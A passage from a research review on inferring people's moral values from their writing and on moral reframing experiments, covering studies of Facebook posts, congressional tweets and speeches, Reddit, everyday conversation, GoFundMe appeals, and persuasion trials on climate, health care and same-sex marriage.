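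Vice words were even less informative. Fairness was the only foundation whose higher scorers used more of its vice words, such as words about cheating. People with higher purity scores used fewer degradation words, so a program that adds virtue and vice words together would partly cancel out the signal. An earlier conference poster, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (2020), reported a similar problem with authority, where higher scorers used fewer vice words.

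Some of the link between people's words and their moral concerns also reflects their age and sex. Women used care words about 46 percent more often than men of the same age with the same MFQ scores. Controlling for age and sex reduced the link between care scores and care words from 18 to 11 percent.

Much of the signal came from what people talk about in daily life. People with high purity scores wrote about prayer, quoted the Bible and thanked God, and they swore less and wrote less about sex. Those with high authority scores wrote more about family, socializing and everyday events, and those with high loyalty scores wrote more about team sports and honoring members of the military. People who scored high on fairness wrote more about health care, human rights and gun control. Most annotators would label a post about Sunday's game non-moral, since it contains no moral argument, but it is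 still weak evidence of how much its writer values loyalty.

This makes it hard to say what the models learned. A model that recognizes churchgoers will predict purity scores fairly well, because religious people tend to score high on purity, but it may not be able to distinguish one churchgoer's score from another's. Controlling for religion and politics would test this, but the researchers could control only for age and sex, since fewer than one in five participants had given a usable answer about their religion or politics. Testing the models only among Christians, or only among conservatives, would show how much they capture about moral concerns beyond group membership.

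The participants had also chosen to visit a website about morality and to share their Facebook accounts, and most came from Western countries. The results might differ for people who post less freely, or in places where nearly everyone prays in public.

### Have newer models done better?

There is no good evidence yet that current large language models are better at predicting people's questionnaire answers from their writing. Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook test with one on a similar scale. The original results give one reason to expect limited gains, because BERT was significantly better than GloVe only for care, even though it is much more sophisticated and GloVe ignores context. The limit may be the amount of text, 1,158 words per person, rather than the method of analysing it. However, the researchers only averaged BERT's vectors, while a current model could process all 40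 posts together and reason about the person who wrote them.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) used conventional classifiers to predict the moral concerns of YourMorals participants from 3,641 of their texts. The average F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for random guessing. Individual cues were weak here too. The strongest correlation they highlight, between purity scores and words about religion, was .21, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation. The correlation between loyalty scores and words about family was .11.

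They mainly wanted to know what happens when people let a language model polish their writing. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, all older models by now, rewrite the texts with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase them. F1 fell to 0.58, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing. They also became more likely to predict strong moral concerns, although the writers' questionnaire answers had not changed. Purity scores were still linked to religious words, but no longer to purity words. The classifiers had learned from the original texts, so retraining them on polished ones might recover some of the loss. But even if classifiers improve, texts may be becoming less informative about the people who post them.

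*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used a large language model to predict people's answers to every question in a values survey from their chats with a chatbot. The study had only 20 participants. They chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that was told to behave like a good friend and given no instructions about values. Each participant sent an average of 159 messages. They also filled in the survey, which has 57 questions and is based on a newer version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values.

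The predictions matched people's answers moderately well once the questions were combined into values. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy. The survey also measures different things from the MFQ, so the result can't be compared with an R² of 21 percent for purity.

The participants noticed that the model could only use what they happened to mention. One said that if he kept talking about his job, its description of him would be based only on his job. Another found that when the model guessed about subjects he had never discussed, it ranked technology and math above everything else.

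Having a language model label the values in each of a person's posts and adding up the labels may not solve this problem, because people disagree about such labels, as they do about labels for moral foundations. In *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people labeled Schwartz values in 5,211 social media posts, and they agreed little with one another or with methods based on language models.

### The case against the questionnaire

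All these studies treat the questionnaire answers as correct and count any mismatch as an error in reading the text. When the model's prediction differed from a participant's own answer, Yun and colleagues left open in their interviews whether the model had failed or had detected something the participant didn't know about themselves.

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues argued in *Values in Words* (2015) that the questionnaire is often the weaker measure. They object that it makes people rate themselves on a list of values that researchers drew up in advance. Many people, if asked to say in their own words what guides their lives, would give an answer like being a good mother, which has no exact counterpart on the list. Researchers also usually check the questionnaire against other self-ratings, so they are comparing one part of a person's self-image with another.

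To test the alternative, they recruited 767 people online to do three tasks in random order. Participants wrote about their most important values and about everything they had done in the past week, for at least six minutes each, and filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate 57 values as guiding principles in their lives. A program grouped words that often occurred together into 16 themes for the essays on values, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 for the essays on behavior, such as chores, gaming and family care. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

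People's essays matched their survey answers about values only weakly. Some links made sense, such as the one between writing about religion and scoring high on tradition, but they were much weaker than Boyd and colleagues would expect from two measures of the same thing. The essays were also better than the survey at predicting what people had done. Essay themes were related to 14 of the 27 behavior themes and survey scores to 6, counting only relationships with an R² of at least 1 percent (a correlation of at least 0.1).

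Testing 16 essay themes but only 10 survey values against each behavior isn't enough to explain the difference. With 767 people, chance alone would produce two or three correlations of this size for the essays and one or two for the survey.

A more serious problem is that people also described their behavior themselves, in an essay written in the same session as the one about their values. Someone who likes to write about their children will probably do so in both essays. "Child" is even an example word for both a value theme (family growth) and a behavior theme (family care). Boyd and colleagues had also asked about recent behavior with a conventional questionnaire, and they mention that its answers corresponded very strongly with the behavior essays, which suggests that those essays were reasonably accurate. But they don't report whether the values essays also predicted the questionnaire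 answers better than the survey did, which would have been a fairer test.

One of the paper's examples shows how crude the text scores can be. It describes a participant's survey scores as giving no sign of strong values, and their 84-word essay as seeming to reveal clear ones. The essay scores 5.95 percent on "growth", compared with an average of 2.48 percent. That score amounts to five words, and exactly five words in the essay match the theme's examples: "life" three times and "live" twice. The high score for "work" comes from four words, two of which are "best", in "try my best" and "hoping for the best". The survey does seem informative, because it shows that this person cares much less about power than about the other values.

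Boyd and colleagues then applied their word lists to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had taken the survey. Value words were again related to many more behavior themes than the survey scores were. The researchers removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but this time they measured values and behavior from the same posts. Somebody who writes "God" and "church" is likely to write "Lord" and "worship" as well, so the two measures would be expected to correlate. Some of the behavior themes, such as severe weather, are also things people write about rather than things they do.

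### What would settle the dispute

The low R² for fairness shows that at least one of the two measures is poor, or that they measure different things, but it doesn't show which. Facebook posts reveal almost nothing about people's concern for fairness if the MFQ measures that concern well, but if it measures it badly, the posts might reveal a good deal that the comparison can't detect.

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) analyzes the values expressed in online communities and describes its methods as a complement to surveys rather than a replacement. This approach is easier to defend for communities than for individuals, because what a community says in public is part of what the researcher wants to know.

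Yun and colleagues had a language model answer questions in each participant's place, sometimes using the person's chats and sometimes only their survey scores. Without knowing which was which, the participants rated how much each answer was like them. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 77 for the chat version, 73 for the survey version, and 51 for a version with random values. These ratings may not settle which source gives the more accurate portrait. The chat version's small lead may come from style, since the model had examples of the person's writing and the ratings covered both style and content. The test also relies on people's ideas about themselves, which Boyd and colleagues distrust in questionnaires.

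Later behavior would be better evidence, provided that someone other than the participant records it. A study could collect a few hundred people's MFQ answers and a year of their posts, then track their donations, volunteering and attendance at religious services for the next year. Researchers would predict this behavior from the questionnaire, from the posts, and from both together. If using both predicts behavior better than using one source alone, the added source contains something about people's values that the other misses. This could easily be true of both sources, perhaps with the posts predicting better for purity and the questionnaire for fairness.

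The study would also have to record what people did before it began. Someone who posts about volunteering at a food bank will probably volunteer again, and a model could predict this from the posts without measuring the person's values. Even with that record, behavior is an imperfect test of values. Someone who cares deeply about suffering may have no money to give, and someone else may donate because their employer matches the gift.

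## How moral language changes with power, audience and setting

People's posts predict their questionnaire answers poorly, and one reason may be that moral language also depends on the situation. A politician in opposition has more reason to sound outraged than one in government, and many people discuss politics differently with allies than with strangers. Large collections of tweets, speeches and recorded conversations show some of these shifts, although the people recorded in them have rarely filled in a questionnaire.

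### Members of Congress in and out of power

Wang and Inbar analyzed 687,360 tweets that members of Congress posted from 578 accounts between January 2016 and January 2018. They scored the virtue and vice sides of each foundation separately using DDR, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a few seed words.

Democrats scored higher than Republicans in all ten categories, although surveys would lead us to expect Republicans to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. The gap ranged from 0.19 standard deviations for the virtue side of loyalty to 0.39 for the vice side of fairness. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Democratic score would be higher than a randomly chosen Republican one 55 to 61 percent of the time, so the two parties' scores overlap heavily.

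Both parties' scores rose after Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2016. The Democrats' scores rose by 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, while the Republicans' rose by no more than 0.22, and by less than 0.10 in several categories. In a separate analysis of the trend over time, the Democrats' scores jumped at election day in every category except the virtue side of care. The members elected that day did not take their seats until January, so their arrival can't easily explain the jump.

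Wang and Inbar then scored 2,630,688 speeches from the floor of the House and Senate between 1981 and the start of 2017. They left out earlier speeches because Democrats had controlled both chambers almost without a break since the 1930s, so "minority party" would nearly always have meant "Republicans". Over these 36 years, Democrats scored higher in only two of the ten categories, the virtue sides of care (by 0.15 standard deviations) and fairness (by 0.17). Control of the chamber had a more consistent effect:

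| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Minority party scored higher | 7 categories | 7 categories |
| No significant difference | Fairness virtue, authority vice | Purity vice |
| Majority party scored higher | Authority virtue | Authority virtue, fairness virtue |

The pattern was the same whichever party was in the minority. The exception for authority makes sense, since that category includes respect and obedience, which appeal more to people in charge. For the other categories, Wang and Inbar suggest that a party under threat defends its identity by treating its own values as sacred and its opponents as wicked. Earlier research also found that minority parties speak in more black-and-white terms. A party that needs to win back a majority also has a practical reason to use moral language, because it motivates supporters and spreads well.

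Power explains the tweets less well than the speeches. Republicans won the presidency in 2016 but still moralized somewhat more afterwards, and Democrats were the minority in both chambers before and after the election. In the floor speeches, control of the presidency affected only four categories, and by no more than about 0.07 standard deviations. Wang and Inbar therefore think that something else also contributed to the jump in the tweets, such as Trump's divisiveness, the surprise of Hillary Clinton's defeat or the habits of Twitter users.

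The method may also have contributed to this result. Democrats scored higher on words for both purity and depravity, and for both loyalty and betrayal. They may have tweeted more about political conflict and less about things like county fairs and office hours. Almost any angry political tweet is closer in meaning to both "justice" and "treason" than an invitation to a ribbon-cutting is. DDR agreed well with human coders on the speeches too (a mean F1 of .791), but when all ten scores rise together, they are weak evidence about any one foundation.

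Whatever the cause, these results are a problem for inferring values from word use. If word use reflected values directly, Democratic legislators would value authority and purity more than Republicans do, and would have come to value them considerably more in the weeks after an election. Parties would also gain moral concerns when they lose a chamber and drop them when they win it back. Nobody gave these legislators the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, so Democratic politicians might really differ from Democratic voters. But such a difference could explain only a stable gap between the parties, not one that changes with election results.

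### Politicians and ordinary users

Tweets by the general public come closer to the survey pattern. Sterling and Jost (2017), in *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, analyzed 11 million tweets by nearly 25,000 U.S. residents, along with 59,000 tweets by 388 members of Congress. The table shows which side used more language related to each foundation, or rated it higher in surveys:

| Foundation | Surveys | Residents' tweets | Congress, 2014 | Congress, 2016–2018 (Wang and Inbar) |
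|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberals | Depends on sophistication | Liberals | Democrats |
| Fairness | Liberals | Liberals | Liberals | Democrats |
| Loyalty | Conservatives | Conservatives | Liberals | Democrats |
| Authority | Conservatives | Conservatives | Conservatives | Democrats |
| Purity | Conservatives | Conservatives | Liberals | Democrats |

"Sophistication" here means knowing about politics and tending to form political views. Liberals used more care language than conservatives among less sophisticated residents, but the reverse was true among more sophisticated ones. The gaps on loyalty and authority were also wider among more sophisticated residents. *Psychology and morality of political extremists* also reports that its 5,000 liberal and 5,000 conservative Twitter users mostly fit moral foundations theory. These gaps may still be small, since even a tiny difference is easy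 to detect in a sample of 11 million tweets, and Frimer's replication of the sermon study found very small differences.

The best evidence that the speaker matters comes from a comparison within Sterling and Jost's study. They used the same dictionary to count words in residents' and legislators' tweets, so the method can't explain why the political side that used more loyalty and purity language differed between the two groups. Politicians address voters, donors and reporters, and often have staff who write for them. A resident's tweets are probably a less calculated sample of what that person cares about, though they are still public.

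The remaining disagreement, over authority, might be due to the different methods, since Sterling and Jost counted words and Wang and Inbar measured similarity. But the two sets of congressional tweets also come from different years, when the balance of power was different.

The topic can also affect which side uses more of a given kind of moral language. Wang and Inbar review earlier research on Senate debates about abortion, in which Republicans used more purity language than Democrats but also more fairness language. In *New York Times* opinion pieces on stem-cell research, supporters used more language about harm, and only opponents used purity language. Texts on just one of these issues would give a misleading picture of how the two sides moralize in general.

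*Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026) supports the same point with a larger and more recent collection of 1,578,057 posts by members of Congress from 2019 to 2023. During that period, Democrats won back first the House and then the Senate and presidency. The parties no longer differed meaningfully in the kinds of moral language they used, but they used it for different purposes. Republicans, for example, used the language of care and harm to attack Democratic economic policies, while Democrats used it to attack Trump's immigration policies. If the Democrats' lead from 2016 to 2018 had reflected their values, it should have lasted longer.

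People who use the same word about the same issue may not be expressing the same concern. *Lexical ambiguity in political rhetoric* compares the contexts in which politicians use moral terms and finds that liberals and conservatives attach systematically different meanings to similar words. Haidt's reader had made the same point about "respect".

Burnett and Atari (2026), however, report distinct moral profiles for Democrats and Republicans in *The Moral Values of Congress*, based on 17 million passages of congressional speech going back to 1873. Their conference abstract doesn't give the size of the differences, and even very small differences would be detectable in a collection this large. The party labels also changed meaning over that period. Wang and Inbar point out that the ideological makeup of the two parties was so different before the civil rights era that comparing them across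 longer periods isn't very meaningful.

Burnett and Atari also found that changes in how much newspapers moralized came before similar changes in Congress. This suggests that legislators partly follow the public mood, or that newspapers and legislators respond to the same events at different speeds. Rivalry between parties also influences moral language. *When do political parties moralize?* examines parliamentary speeches on immigration from eight Western democracies, covering up to six decades. As parties moved further apart on the issue, they all tended to use more moral language.

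### Among allies and in mixed company

An audience can change what people say even when their job and share of power stay the same. Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025), in *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, tested this with comments by about 1.1 million Reddit users from 2006 to 2022. They measured how strongly people associate their own political side with good and the other side with bad, not which moral foundations people use.

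The researchers sorted Reddit's forums by who takes part in them. Left-wing forums included r/democrats but also r/vegetarian, and right-wing ones included r/Conservative and r/Hunting. Mixed forums, such as r/Music and r/Parenting, were nonpolitical, and most of their users took no part in partisan forums. Users counted as left-wing if they had written at least ten comments in left-wing forums, at least ten in mixed ones and none in right-wing ones. The rule for right-wing users mirrored this.

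The researchers trained a separate word embedding on the comments from each side in each setting. They then gave every word two scores, one for whether it was closer to words like "republican" or "democrat" and one for whether it was closer to words like "moral" or "immoral". They used the correlation between the two scores to measure how far a group moralizes politics. The correlation is positive if Republican-sounding words also tend to sound moral, and negative if Democratic-sounding words do.

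| | Among allies | In mixed company |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Right-wing users | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Left-wing users moralized politics to the same degree among allies and in mixed company. Right-wing users did so more strongly than the left among allies and less strongly in mixed company. The right's lead among allies came from explicitly political forums like r/Conservative, where the correlation was 0.43. In right-wing forums about other subjects, it was 0.23, similar to the left's 0.24 to 0.26 (ignoring the sign).

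Each user had written in both kinds of forum, so different membership is unlikely to explain the change, though the most active users may differ between the two. Because the embeddings describe whole groups, they can't show how many individuals toned down their language.

Measurement noise could also explain part of the drop in correlation from 0.40 to 0.12. In mixed forums, the words that left-wing users most associated with the right included "fundamentalist", "homophobic" and "anti-science", which are clearly moral and political. The words that right-wing users most associated with the left included "zoo", "hostel" and "waterloo", which have no obvious moral or political meaning. Mamakos and colleagues acknowledge that their political scale may have been noisier for right-wing users, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero. But the scale might be noisy because right-wing users rarely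 talk about Democrats in these forums, which would itself be a sign of restraint.

Self-censorship may explain such restraint, since surveys suggest that conservatives feel less free to speak their minds than liberals do. Conservatives may also be more inclined to follow the norms of a nonpolitical forum, or liberals may carry their political identity into more situations. Mamakos and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. If any of them is right, a researcher would be wrong to conclude from r/Parenting comments alone that right-wing users see politics in less moral terms.

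### How much of everyday talk is moral?

Politicians' tweets and arguments on Reddit are unusual kinds of speech. The psychologists who found moral language in only 2.2 percent of Facebook posts also studied ordinary conversation. They had 542 Americans use an app that recorded short snippets of sound at random moments of the day. At least three trained students checked each of the 50,961 transcribed snippets for moral content. They found it in 4.7 percent, including 0.8 percent with only general terms like "wrong" or "bad" that don't belong to any foundation.

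People think they moralize far more than they do. When psychologists asked a separate sample of 581 people how much of their daily conversation touches on morality, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. The researchers suggest that people overestimate because a few memorable arguments come to mind easily, being asked about morality makes them search for examples, and they like to present themselves as moral.

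This is plausible, but the two percentages measure different things. Participants estimated a share of conversations, while the recorder captured short snippets of them. If a typical conversation were as long as five snippets and moral content were scattered at random, the share of conversations with at least one moral snippet would be 1 − 0.953⁵, or 21 percent, almost exactly what people estimated. Moral remarks probably cluster together, which would lower this figure, but some of the gap would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect.

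The 4.7 percent also depends on how the researchers combined the students' answers into one label. They report a PABAK of 0.80, which means that two students disagreed about 10 percent of the time. If this refers to the choice between moral and non-moral, and three students read each snippet, they must have split on about 15 percent of the snippets, because every split produces disagreement in two of the three pairs. At least one student would then have seen something moral in 15 to 20 percent of the snippets, so under the "any annotator" rule the share of everyday talk labeled moral would be three or four times as high.

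The participants came from studies of meditation, breast cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults, and older people, so they weren't typical Americans either. In the recordings, care was the most common concern, and purity came up more often than fairness, largely because of the meditation group. On Facebook, fairness made up nearly half of all moral content. The medium and the sample can therefore change both how often people moralize and which foundations seem to matter most.

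Moral language is rare in everyday talk, but researchers partly filled the Twitter and Reddit collections with texts that resembled it. A classifier trained on these collections can therefore greatly overestimate moral content in ordinary posts. Suppose it finds 80 percent of moral posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 Facebook posts, of which 22 are moral, it would flag about 18 of the 22 and another 98 by mistake. A researcher who counted the flags would conclude that about 12 percent of the posts were moral, more than five times the true share. Labeling a random sample of the new posts by hand would reveal the error and let the researcher correct the estimate.

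### Retweets and donations

Observational data, such as records of what people share or pay for, can also show how people respond to moral language. Fu and Rizoiu used CHARM, their fine-tuned classifier, to study retweets about Covid-19 between March 25 and April 16, 2020. They gave each user a moral profile by averaging the foundation scores of that user's most strongly moral tweets. They counted a pair of users as an endorsement if one had retweeted the other more than five times. For comparison, they used pairs who were two steps apart in the retweet network and had no endorsement between them.

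Fu and Rizoiu then trained a model to tell the two kinds of pair apart. It reached an AUC of .92 using the moral profiles and other information, such as follower counts, activity and the similarity of the users' biographies. Without the moral profiles it reached .90, so the profiles added little. But the author's moral scores alone gave an AUC of .84, and the retweeter's alone gave .72. They conclude that endorsement is linked more closely to the author's moral framing than to the retweeter's moral profile.

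The model's ability to recognize popular accounts may explain this result just as well. A politician or news outlet retweeted by thousands of people appears in many endorsed pairs, so the model can learn to recognize that account from its particular combination of moral scores. Testing the model only on authors it had never seen would rule this out, but Fu and Rizoiu do not report such a test.

Fu and Rizoiu also found that users who endorsed each other's tweets had similar profiles. The correlation was highest for loyalty (.46) and lowest for purity (.27). These correlations could arise even if moral language didn't persuade anyone to retweet. People mostly follow accounts that share their politics and interests, and those accounts discuss the same topics in the same terms. If the profiles included retweeted text, which Fu and Rizoiu don't mention removing, some similarity would be automatic,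 because the retweeter's score would partly measure the original tweeter's words. They had three people label 100 of the tweets, and CHARM's scores matched their labels reasonably well overall (an AUC of .84). But only five of these tweets expressed the virtue side of loyalty and six the vice side, too few to judge how well CHARM measures loyalty, the foundation with the highest correlation.

Donating costs people more than retweeting. In *Moral Framing and Online Fundraising Outcomes*, Kim and Hemphill (2026) studied 14,088 American campaigns on the fundraising website GoFundMe. They used word vectors to score each appeal on three scales, from harm to care, from unfairness to fairness, and from betrayal to loyalty. An appeal that describes injuries at length scores toward harm, and one that talks about family and community scores toward loyalty.

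The relationship with donations varied by type of campaign. The table converts their regression results into the approximate change in the number of donations when a score moves by 0.01, which is about one standard deviation:

| Type of campaign | Toward harm | Toward loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | −2.5% | −0.2% |
| Emergencies | +2.7% | +12% |
| Medical | −0.9% | +5.5% |
| Memorials | +1.4% | +5% |

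Fairness language showed no clear relationship with donations. Loyalty language was also associated with average gifts about 3 percent larger for animals and 6 percent larger for emergencies, while harm language was not associated with larger gifts. Kim and Hemphill report that emphasizing harm was associated with more donations in both emergency and memorial campaigns. But their test for memorials shows only that the relationship differs from the one for animals, and the 1.4 percent increase for memorials could easily be due to chance.

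These comparisons control for the length of the appeal, its general tone, the number of photos and the amount requested, but not for the facts behind the appeal. A family whose house has burned down will write more about harm than one with a flooded basement, and will probably receive more donations however it words the request. Someone with many friends has more reason to mention "community" and more people to ask for money. One of the paper's examples of loyalty framing is an appeal about a man who had served his community for 35 years, and his neighbors may have given because they knew him.

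Kim and Hemphill found a similar pattern on Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in poorer countries. In the food and retail categories, requests that emphasized harm or loyalty attracted more loans. But all 13,411 requests they analyzed had reached their goal, and they held the size of the goal constant. More loans therefore means that more lenders split the same sum, not that the borrower raised more money.

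Kim and Hemphill don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They suggest that more information about fundraisers and donors would let researchers match similar campaigns with different wording. This would help, but matching can only account for recorded differences, and the size of a fundraiser's circle of friends is hard to record. A fundraising site could instead write two versions of the same appeal, one stressing the injury and the other the community, and show each visitor one of them at random. The facts and the fundraiser's friends would be the same for both versions, so any difference in donations beyond chance would come from the wording.

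## Experiments on matching arguments to an audience's morals

Since about 2010, psychologists have run many randomized experiments on moral reframing, which means arguing for a political position in terms of the audience's moral concerns instead of the speaker's. The hypothesis is that people who normally oppose a position will move toward it if an argument ties it to something they already consider right. If so, an environmentalist would persuade conservatives better by saying that pollution defiles the land than by saying that it harms wildlife.

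Advocates rarely match their arguments to an audience's morals unprompted. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, and offered persuasive writers a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9 percent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74 percent appealed to care or fairness. About a third contradicted conservative morals, for example by telling readers that their religion had no place in the law. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, only 8 percent appealed to care or fairness.

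### Purity and the environment

The first well-known test of reframing concerned the environment. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that care was the most common moral concern in 232 American opinion pieces and 51 online videos on the subject. They suspected that conservatives were unmoved partly because they kept hearing arguments suited to liberals. *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* found that Norwegian opinion articles on climate change increasingly emphasized care and equality over loyalty, authority and purity.

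To test this, they recruited 308 people through Craigslist and had each read one of three articles. The care article described the destruction of the environment and urged people to protect it. Its pictures showed tree stumps, a barren reef and land cracked by drought. The purity article described how contaminated the environment had become and urged people to clean it up. Its pictures showed smog over a city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking dirty water. The control article was about the history of neckties.

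The purity article worked best on the more conservative participants. The table shows how many points higher they scored after reading it than after reading each of the other articles:

| | Compared with the care article | Compared with the necktie article |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the environment | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Support for environmental laws | 0.56 | 0.29 (possibly chance) |
| Belief in global warming | 0.64 | 0.42 |

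Liberals' concern for the environment was about the same whichever article they read. In the purity group, conservatives' concern almost matched theirs.

The comparison with the necktie article better measures how much the purity article shifted people's views, because conservatives scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower after the care article than after the necktie article. That gap inflates the first column, though it may be due to chance.

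The result for "conservatives" also applies more to moderates than to committed conservatives. The researchers fitted a line through everyone's answers and read off the value for someone one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant. Because the sample leaned liberal, that point is 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), barely past the middle.

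### Health care, the military, marriage and language

In 2015 Feinberg and Willer extended the test to other issues and to liberal audiences. They wrote most of the articles with words from the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, such as "unclean" and "disgusting" for purity, and checked in pilot tests that readers saw the intended foundation. They measured attitudes on scales from 1 to 5.

| Position | Reframed article | Comparison article | Participants | Gain in the target group (95% interval) |
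|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the Affordable Care Act | Purity: people without insurance spread disease | Fairness: health coverage is a right | 258 | Conservatives: 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| For high military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people get ahead | Loyalty and authority: it unites the nation and makes it great | 306 | Liberals: 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| For same-sex marriage | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | 261, including the skiing group | Conservatives: 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |
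| For same-sex marriage | Loyalty, as above | The history of skiing | Same experiment | Conservatives: 0.52 (0.02 to 1.02) |
| For English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | The history of neckties | 278 | Liberals: 0.42 (0.07 to 0.77) |

The gains are all in the same direction, but several of the intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates. The interval for universal health care in general, as opposed to the Affordable Care Act, includes zero.

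In the marriage experiment, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after the loyalty article than after either the fairness article or the article about skiing. The skiing comparison rules out the possibility that the loyalty article did better only because the fairness article annoyed conservatives. The loyalty article may have a drawback, since liberals supported same-sex marriage 0.44 points less after reading it than after reading the fairness article. But neither group of liberals differed reliably from those who read about skiing, and most studies find no effect on people who already agree.

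Feinberg and Willer think reframing works because readers see a match between the argument and their own moral convictions, which are central to their identity and hard to set aside. Most of the experiments used political ideology as a stand-in for those convictions, but participants in the official English experiment also completed the MFQ. Those who valued fairness highly compared with the other foundations supported official English 0.48 points more after reading the fairness article than after reading the necktie article. There was no reliable difference among those who valued fairness less.

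In the marriage experiment, conservatives also said the loyalty article resonated more with their values, and this rating statistically accounted for part of the article's effect. This is weaker evidence, because people who have just been persuaded by an article will probably say it fits their values.

In a later review, *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) discuss two other ways a match might persuade readers. It may make an argument easier to follow, or suggest that the writer is on their side. In one preregistered experiment (with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance), conservatives supported a Democratic presidential candidate more when he talked about patriotism and tradition than when he talked about social justice. They knew he was an opponent, which suggests that reframing doesn't work only by making the source seem to be on the reader's side.

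### Later tests

The 2019 review lists successes on several other subjects. In California, arguments for legalizing undocumented immigrants persuaded conservatives only when they appealed to family unity. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Völkel and Feinberg, 2016) found that conservatives supported Donald Trump less after reading that he had been disloyal in avoiding the Vietnam draft than after reading that he discriminated against minorities. In another study, Feinberg and a colleague got liberals and conservatives to donate more to charities usually associated with the other side.

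This summary comes from the technique's leading proponents and gives no average effect size. They do mention inconsistent results. One team, for example, framed positions in single sentences and mostly strengthened views people already held. It changed some conservatives' minds in one of its two studies and no liberals' minds in either. Feinberg and Willer suggest that such short messages may be too weak. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if researchers can blame every failure on a weak message. They would have to establish before the experiment that a message is strong enough.

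*Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 715 Americans, found that matching a climate message to a person's moral foundations did not increase their support for climate policies. Participants filled in a short version of the MFQ, then read either a message of just under 100 words based on one foundation or only its neutral opening statement. The choice of message explained 0.6 percent of the variation in support, which is indistinguishable from zero, while people's own foundation scores explained another 29 percent.

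People who cared little about loyalty did find the loyalty message less effective than the neutral statement, and the same was true of care. But people who valued these foundations highly did not find the matching message reliably more effective. The researchers point out that support was already high, at 5.1 out of 7, and that Americans may have had firmer views on climate change than when Feinberg and Willer ran their experiment. They also used one foundation per message, whereas some successful studies had combined several.

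One of those successful studies appealed to patriotism to win conservatives over to environmental protection. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports a preregistered replication of it and, as the title indicates, emphasizes the limits of the approach.

A meta-analysis of 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants found that messages and other interventions had a small average effect on climate attitudes. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. It did not differ reliably by type of intervention or by participants' politics. Moral reframing could still be an exception, but these results are a reason to be suspicious of the large effects in the early experiments.

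### Which values does the audience hold?

An advocate addressing conservatives can choose a foundation that they value more than liberals do, such as purity, or the one that they value most. These may be different foundations. Even politically moderate Americans score far higher on care than on purity in the MFQ, so someone can value purity much more than a typical liberal does and still value care more.

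In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested climate messages matched to people's moral values in three experiments with 3,455 participants. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages matched to a person's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and policy support across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about a person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

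Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, reached a compatible conclusion in a study of 375 people and nine moral issues. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity swayed conservatives, while arguments from care and fairness swayed both liberals and conservatives. If this is right, care and fairness are the safer choice for a mixed audience. In their review, Feinberg and Willer had instead recommended reframed arguments for such audiences, reasoning that these win over opponents and do not seem to put off supporters.

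These results don't explain why the care article failed with conservatives in 2013. Conservative readers may have cared about suffering but heard the argument too often, or they may have taken it as a sign that the writer was liberal.

The experiments show that an advocate needs to know the particular person's values. Canvassers can ask people about theirs. In a field experiment that Feinberg and Willer describe, abortion-rights canvassers persuaded residents by appealing to a value the residents had mentioned earlier in the conversation. Guessing people's values from what they write would be much riskier, since Facebook posts are a poor guide to an individual's moral concerns.

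There is little evidence on whether the effects last. Feinberg and Willer measured attitudes right after people read the articles. They cite one experiment by other researchers in which messages based on loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effects persisted over 14 weeks. That is encouraging, but people can take up recycling without changing their politics, so it is weak evidence on whether a conservative who comes to support the Affordable Care Act will still support it in three months.

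### Supporters who won't pass the message on

Most of these experiments show the message directly to the people it is meant to persuade. Real campaigns often depend on supporters to spread their messages, and those supporters may dislike a message written for the other side.

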